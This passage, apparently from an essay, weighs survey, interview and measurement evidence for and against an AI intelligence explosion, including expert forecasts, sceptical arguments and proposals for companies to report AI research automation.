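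This condition holds if the system either already knows enough or learns fast enough, so it can be more likely than either alternative alone. For example, if there were a 30% chance that the system already knew enough, and otherwise a 40% chance that it learned fast enough, the condition would hold with a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 58%. These numbers are only illustrative, as Luuk assigns no probabilities to the conditions. Luuk expects fast learning to fail where it requires physical experiments, but much less so in purely digital fields. Together, the conditions are sufficient for a fast catastrophe, but Luuk doesn't show that they are necessary, so refuting one of them might leave other routes open.

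### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, according to its *FAQ*. Its newest results are from 2024 and appear in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with the headline that advanced AI may arrive "sooner than we thought". The median answers about an intelligence explosion hardly changed between 2016 and 2023. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024), and about 300 of them answered each question about an explosion.

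Respondents said how likely they found this argument to be "broadly correct": if AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress will speed up, including progress in AI, and within five years this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast. Other questions were about what would happen after *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

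| Question | Median in 2016 | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Technological progress is dramatically faster 2 years after high-level machine intelligence | 20% | 20% |
| The same, 30 years after | 80% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than humans 2 years after | 10% | 10% |
| The same, 30 years after | 50% | 60% |

The questions in the last two rows are the closest to whether superintelligence will follow quickly, and the answer depends on what "quickly" means. The median researcher in 2023 thought it unlikely within two years but more likely than not within thirty, which meets Chalmers's standard of decades. The argument in the first question is easier to accept because it claims only that the loop *could* have this effect. It also concerns technology in general, so someone who expects AI itself to improve very fast might still reject the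 argument because factories and experiments are slow.

Responses varied widely around the medians. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016, 29% of respondents thought the argument was likely or quite likely to be correct, 21% gave it about even odds, and 50% thought it was unlikely or quite unlikely.

People who answer such surveys may also differ from those who don't. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) criticizes an older survey by Müller and Bostrom on these grounds, arguing that people willing to predict when human-level AI will arrive probably already take the idea seriously. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded to their survey at similar rates. This eases concern about bias from the traits they could compare, but less so about bias from interest in the subject.

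Even a perfectly representative sample of experts could be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version of the set. The problems change over time, so later scores may be lower, but the median forecast seems to have been about five years too late.

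Interviews give a better idea of the reasons behind such forecasts. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing ever better AI, faster each time, until the process sustains itself without people. Only two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth because of technical constraints. Eleven mentioned computing power, and 15 distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, often expecting good ideas to be harder to automate.

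Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers see the newest systems first, which is a reason to listen to them. But people who believe in that path may also be more likely to join these companies, and the companies have an incentive to impress investors. Academics have the opposite incentive. One participant said that raising such scenarios could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of their 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, so their sample can't be used to estimate how common each view is.

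### A warning and a sceptical reply

All of these surveys and interviews predate the evidence of 2026, which Chan and colleagues had when they published their paper in September. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They say that preliminary and sometimes mixed evidence suggests an intelligence explosion is possible, but they don't estimate its probability.

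Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion because the stakes are high and there may be little time to act once one begins. That position needs much less evidence than the claim Thorstad attacks, that we should expect an explosion. If the probability were 5%, Thorstad could reasonably say that nobody should expect an explosion, but governments could still have good reason to prepare for one. The famous signatories show that leading scientists take the possibility seriously, but they aren't evidence of what most scientists think, because people who disagreed had no reason to sign.

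In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi reaches the opposite assessment and finds no empirical support for an intelligence explosion. He argues that in sixty years no system has kept improving itself, experiments have levelled off after a cycle or two, and people have devised every major new design. He concludes that this record should make people more sceptical.

The lack of an intelligence explosion so far is evidence against the explosion hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis made one likely by now. Suppose the hypothesis starts with a 50% chance of being true. If it implied a 90% chance of an explosion by 2025, the absence of one would lower its probability to about 9%. If it implied only a 10% chance, its probability would fall only to about 47%. El Louadi's argument therefore counts heavily against Good, who expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth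 century. It counts much less against the view that an explosion begins once AI can do most AI research, because AI couldn't do that during those sixty years.

El Louadi observes that yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Those gains would have shrunk even if AI progress had been speeding up, because MMLU scores can't exceed 100% and the best models were close to that limit by 2025.

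METR's estimates suggest that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic, so his claim that progress shows no sign of acceleration is out of date. But he is still right that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, and Chan and colleagues don't claim that anyone has.

### What measurements can and cannot show

Even a clear acceleration would not settle the matter. Ord warns that returns over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. His warning concerns growth towards infinity, but finite forecasts have a similar problem. Suppose that software efficiency first doubles in six months and that each doubling takes a sixth less time than the one before. The first five doublings would be the same whether this pattern then continued or each later doubling took 50% longer than the last.

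| | 32-fold gain | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings keep getting shorter | 21.5 months | 30 months | 35 months |
| Doublings get longer after the fifth | 21.5 months | 6½ years | about 318 years |

For almost two years, even perfect measurements couldn't distinguish the two cases. Ord still counts high returns as some evidence for an explosion and low returns as some evidence against one. He recommends also tracking how the returns change and how far the generation time can fall. He suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times.

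People also disagree about what the measurements mean. METR (2025) therefore worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey, asking eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how much acceleration they would expect in several hypothetical situations. If forecasters still disagree when they all imagine the same situation, better measurements of AI's abilities won't be enough to make them agree.

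Participants in the interviews by Field and colleagues named milestones they would watch for, including AI that could complete 40-hour tasks and AI that made researchers ten times as productive. Going by METR's time horizons and Cotra's rough estimate, AI had reached both by late 2026, yet the pace of AI progress at Anthropic had only about doubled. Reaching these milestones is therefore better evidence that AI is automating research than that an intelligence explosion has begun.

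Comparing automation with the pace of progress would be more informative. If AI took over most of the remaining research at a company and progress hardly sped up, believers should conclude that bottlenecks are strong. Sceptics should change their minds if several generations of AI in a row sped up progress with roughly fixed computing power, and if the returns to research effort stayed above 1 as the easy ideas ran out. Thorstad asks for evidence that growth is fast and a reason to expect it to last, and these results would provide both.

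Outsiders can't run this comparison without data from the companies. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much research AI does, how fast algorithms improve, and how they divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. The comparison may become possible fairly soon, because tentative extrapolations they cite suggest that AI will be able to do AI research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028. If it can by then, and progress is still only about twice as fast as in 2025, an intelligence explosion driven by software will look much less likely. If progress is instead ten times as fast, sceptics would mainly be left to argue about how long that pace could last.
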